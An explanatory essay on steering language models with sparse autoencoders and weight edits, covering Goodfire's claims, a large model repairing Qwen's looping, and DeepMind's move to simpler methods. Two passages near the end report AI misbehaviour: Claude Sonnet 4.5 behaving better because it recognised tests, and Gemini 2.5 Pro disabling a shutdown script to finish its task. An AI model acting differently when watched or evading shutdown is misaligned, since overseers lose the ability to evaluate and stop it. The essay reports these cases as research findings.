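Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* introduced a desktop interface in 2024 for steering Llama 3 8B with SAE features. That November, after working with its first users, Goodfire argued publicly for steering over prompting. It said that a prompt can only ask for conciseness or not, while a feature's strength can be set to any value. It also said that a company with ten customer segments could adjust features for each one instead of maintaining ten prompts, and that each change to a prompt tends to break something that worked before.

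The post's evidence is a chart of average response length at different steering strengths and a screenshot of "Conscious Llama", a model steered to discuss consciousness at length. The post does not compare steering with prompting.

The chart supports the claim of a continuous dial only for average length, and an average can hide answers that grew longer. Prompts also allow more than two settings, since a developer can ask for 50, 100 or 200 words. A fair test would set the same target lengths with the dial and with prompts, then compare how far individual answers miss them.

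The claims about personas and regressions have less evidence to support them. Ten combinations of feature strengths need testing just as ten prompts do, and Hewitt's experiments show that testing two vectors separately may not predict the effect of their sum. Goodfire gave no count of regressions for either method. In AxBench, published the following year, SAE features scored far below prompting, although that benchmark tested concepts rather than length.

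Goodfire limited its claims about steering. It recommended using steering with a carefully written prompt, and recommended fine-tuning for adding new knowledge to a model.

The product's successor, Ember, supported larger models, including Llama 3.3 70B. Goodfire named the retailer Rakuten and two AI safety organisations, Apollo Research and Haize Labs, among its early users. In January 2025, Balsam, McGrath and colleagues publicly released the underlying SAEs in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. At a conference later that year, Mark Bissell of Goodfire used Ember to find and change the cause of one confidentiality failure in a Llama model. The organiser, AI Engineer, describes this result as narrower than the software-style guarantees Goodfire hoped to reach.

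In February 2026, Goodfire added a notice to its older posts saying it had deprecated (begun phasing out) its SAE demo and programming interface. Goodfire gave no reason in the notice, so the decision is not evidence that feature steering worked or failed.

### A large model repairs a small one

The best-documented case is from November 2026. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, asked GPT-6 Astra, a large OpenAI model, to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics without gradient descent. In its thinking mode, where it writes out its reasoning before answering, Qwen often repeats the same few lines until it runs out of tokens. Its developers warn users about this.

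In some of the same post's experiments, Astra read a small network's raw weights without any tools. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, pointed out that the Qwen repair was different. Astra could write Python programs and run Qwen on up to 50 batches of text or practice problems. Astra's instructions also mentioned looping as a possible problem, as ZhiW notes, so Astra confirmed a suspected fault rather than discovering an unknown one.

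*Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) reconstructs the repair from Astra's published logs. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive piece of reasoning and a looping version of it. It ran all eight through Qwen and recorded the residual stream at one layer. It then subtracted the average over the productive texts from the average over the looping ones and scaled the result to length one, which gave a loop direction $u$. This is the CAA recipe, except that Astra averaged over every token.

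Astra then wrote the direction into the weights of the MLPs in layers 15 and 19. From the output vector $w_n$ of each neuron $n$, the edit subtracts $\alpha$ times the part that points along $u$:

$$w_n' = w_n - \alpha\,(u \cdot w_n)\,u.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the neuron no longer writes anything along $u$, as in the refusal edits that Glass and colleagues tested. With $\alpha = 6$, a neuron that used to add 1 unit of $u$ adds −5 units instead. Astra tried several versions on fresh batches of practice problems.

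| Edit in layers 15 and 19 | Accuracy on practice problems |
|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
| Random direction | 12.5% |
| All neurons, $\alpha = 1$ | 33% |
| All neurons, $\alpha = 2$ | 43% |
| All neurons, $\alpha = 3$ | 48% |
| 64 neurons per layer, $\alpha = 6$ | 55% |

The last version, which became the final edit, uses the 64 of 3,584 neurons in each of the two layers that wrote the most $u$ on looping text. Each neuron's output vector has 1,024 numbers, so the edit changes 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model. The random direction did little, so the gain depended on finding the right direction. Finding it took Astra about 15 minutes, but choosing the neurons and the strength took about eight hours of trial and error. Astra had no formula for predicting the best setting.

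### Why the edit counts as steering

Zhi Wang, who posts as ZhiW, and three colleagues at UC San Diego showed that the edit is equivalent to a form of activation steering. If $a_n(h)$ is the activation of neuron $n$ and $S$ is the set of edited neurons, the edit changes what an MLP adds to the stream by

$$\Delta h = -\alpha \left(\sum_{n \in S} a_n(h)\,(u \cdot w_n)\right) u.$$

The edit always pushes along $u$, but the size of the push depends on how active the edited neurons are at each token, whereas a fixed steering vector pushes equally hard on every token. Suppose only two neurons are edited, and their output vectors contain 0.2 and 0.1 units of $u$. On a looping token, with activations of 3 and 2, they would normally add 0.8 units of $u$. The edit contributes −4.8, for a total of −4. On a productive token, with activations of 0.1 and 0, the edit contributes only −0.12.

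Turning a steering vector into a weight edit was not new either, since *Steer2Edit* (2026) had proposed a method in February. However, the UC San Diego group credits Astra with choosing its data well. Directions built from short synthetic pairs worked substantially better than those built from Qwen's own long attempts. A plausible reason is that the two texts in a pair share a subject, so the subject cancels in the subtraction. In real attempts, the looping part comes later in the text and may also be about something else.

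Barry found a smaller difference between the two sources of data, using a more systematic way to choose the neurons. If $v_n$ is the amount of $u$ that the edit adds per unit of neuron $n$'s activation, the push at token $t$ is $v \cdot a_t$, where $a_t$ lists the activations. Barry looked for the smallest edit that pushes away from looping where it should and does almost nothing elsewhere:

$$\min_v \sum_n |v_n| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \begin{cases} v \cdot a_t \le -\delta & \text{on looping tokens} \\ |v \cdot a_t| \le \varepsilon & \text{on productive tokens} \end{cases}$$

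No edit satisfied every condition, so Barry allowed violations but penalised them. This builds a form of specificity into the search, although it limits how hard the edit pushes on productive tokens rather than how much the behaviour changes as a result. The search takes minutes instead of hours.

| | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited Qwen | 7.0% | 14.1% | 22.9% | none |
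| Astra's edit | 50.9% | 68.2% | 61.9% | 130,188 |
| Barry's edit, Astra's direction | 51.7% | 69.6% | 59.7% | 16,291 |
| Barry's edit, direction from Qwen's own attempts | 47.8% | 65.4% | 60.4% | 16,271 |

MATH-500 contains 500 competition problems, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions. The edit that changed an eighth as many weights did about as well as Astra's. Both edits push in the same direction, so changing fewer weights made the intervention smaller but didn't change its effect much.

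An edit may not need to depend on activations to stop loops. In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) used gradient descent to change between 140 and 139,750 of Qwen's weights. Training concentrated the changes in parts of the first three layers whose activity hardly varies. Changing weights that multiply a nearly constant number has nearly the same effect as adding a fixed vector, and adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model matched the accuracy of an edit confined to those parts. Syed's edits differ from Astra's, so this doesn't show that a fixed vector could replace Astra's edit without loss.

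### What improved, and what got worse

In their own tests, Takehi and colleagues ran Qwen in thinking mode with a limit of 32,768 tokens. Maier (2026) gives the scores in *Weight-Space Programming*.

| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that reached the token limit | 93.0% | 33.1% |

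The share of answers that finished rose by about 60 percentage points and the score by about 40, so roughly two thirds of the newly finished answers were correct. Takehi and colleagues accept that the edit removed an obstacle and did not add mathematical ability. When they had Astra edit Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, the Gemma model's MATH-500 score went from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

The effect of the finished edit is reproducible. Barry's run of the edited model scored 50.9% on MATH-500 and Syed's scored 52.1%. It is unknown how often the search that produced the edit would succeed if repeated with 50 batches, because Astra had only one run at each budget. With 10 and 25 batches, the edited model scored only 12.3% and 14.1% on MATH-500. On IFEval, the run with 25 batches did worse than the one with 10 (39.9% against 49.0%).

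The most important comparison is between the edit and turning off thinking mode, which anyone can do and which Qwen's developers do by default. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) describes two independent tests with thinking off. In the first, the unedited model scored between 44.0% and 51.7% on MATH-500 with the same token limit, depending on how one counts the answers. This is about the same as the score with the edit. Only 6 of about 2,000 answers ran out of tokens.

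In the second test, Jonathan Coletti looked for side effects. With thinking off, the edited model scored 43.6% on MATH-500 and the unedited one 45.8%, a loss of 2.2 points with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 4.3. The edited model also lost 1.4 points on GSM8K and 1.7 on IFEval. These losses are small, but they affect people who use the model as its developers recommend. The benchmarks cover mathematics and instruction following, so they don't measure whether the edit changed factual knowledge or refusals.

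The edit's value also depends on how long the model may think. Syed found that, with a limit of about 4,000 tokens, the model with Astra's edit gave finished, correct answers to only 6.7% of MATH-500 questions, compared with 39.5% for one of the gradient-trained edits. At 32,000 tokens, Astra's edit scored 52.1%, against about 46%. Combining it with a gradient-trained edit at half strength raised the score to 62.2% and halved the number of tokens. That score is higher than the unedited model's scores with thinking off, so edits of this kind may have some advantage over the default setting, though the tests used different sampling settings.

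This case supports a limited claim about precise control, because the small model had one frequent fault with a consistent internal direction. Pushing along that direction removed much of the fault. Flattery or hallucination may not have such a direction. Maier reports that Astra failed in all four attempts to identify a flattering version of Gemma 3 270M from its weights alone.

### DeepMind's change of approach

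Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and then gave them lower priority. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from the team reported whether SAEs had helped to detect harmful intent in users' prompts that differed from the training data. Classifiers built on SAE features did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on the model's activations and which also needed little compute.

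In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that sparse autoencoders at first seemed useful for finding misleading correlations and poor-quality data, but that simple methods without them could do much the same.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, December 2025) announced that Nanda's team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now chooses a practical problem, measures progress on a concrete task and tries the simplest methods first. It regrets judging its SAEs mainly by how accurately and sparsely they rebuilt activations, because it could not tell from better scores what the SAEs were good for. It still considers SAEs powerful for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

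How well a direction detects something is only weak evidence of how well it steers the model. A direction can distinguish two kinds of input even if later layers don't respond to it in the way steering requires. In several earlier experiments, directions that detected well steered badly, including the one built to detect backdoors. A mediocre detector could also steer well.

Detection does matter directly when a product steers only under certain conditions. In its post, Goodfire suggested a customer service agent that offers bigger discounts when the model detects anger. Suppose 4% of customers are angry, and the detector catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of everyone else. Among 1,000 customers, it flags 36 who are angry and 48 who aren't. More than half of the steered conversations are with customers who aren't angry, even if the steering works perfectly.

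In a simulation from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. Nobody can use a feature for detection or steering if it is missing from the SAE's dictionary. Recovering features from real models may be easier or harder than in this artificial setup.

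DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that SAEs gave poor results for unlearning, which means removing knowledge or an ability from a model. The post also discusses Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much larger model. Its rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, partly because it could tell that it was being tested. When Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. SAE features did no better than the plain vector. This is a practical success for steering, but researchers used it to examine a model before release rather than to control the model in use.

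The team's investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro, another large model, shows why the team tries simple methods first. The model sometimes disabled a shutdown script to finish its task. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that the behaviour came from confusion about which instruction mattered more. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model complied every time.

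### What a record of use would contain

None of these cases includes measurements of a steered small model in everyday use. The closest is Rakuten's work with Goodfire, which is running in production according to *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a podcast with two Goodfire employees. But that system detects private data in text so that Rakuten doesn't pass it on to other companies. The podcast includes steering only as a demonstration on a model with about a trillion parameters.

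A useful record would include the exact model version, the steering vector, the layer and the relative strength. It would also list the settings the developers tried and rejected, because a success after two attempts is better evidence than one after two hundred. The developers should write down the change they expect before they switch the steering on, because otherwise nobody can use the record to test predictability.

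For the main measurement, the developers would take a random sample of real requests and generate a full answer to each without steering, one with steering, and one with the best prompt they could write in the same amount of time. They would count how many answers each method improved and how many it made worse, rather than report only the average. If 300 randomly chosen requests show no harmful reversal, the true rate is probably below 1%, since a rate of 1% would produce no reversals in a sample that size only about 5% of the time. The developers could also check the same answers for side effects such as invented facts, unwanted refusals and text that never ends.

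Takehi and colleagues set a good example of openness in the Astra case by publishing their prompts, Astra's code and the edited weights. Within a day, an outsider had reproduced the looping and tested the unedited model with thinking off. A company can't publish its customers' conversations, but it could publish the counts and the settings. It would also need to repeat the measurement after every model update, because further training can bring back a behaviour even when the edit that removed it is still in the weights.
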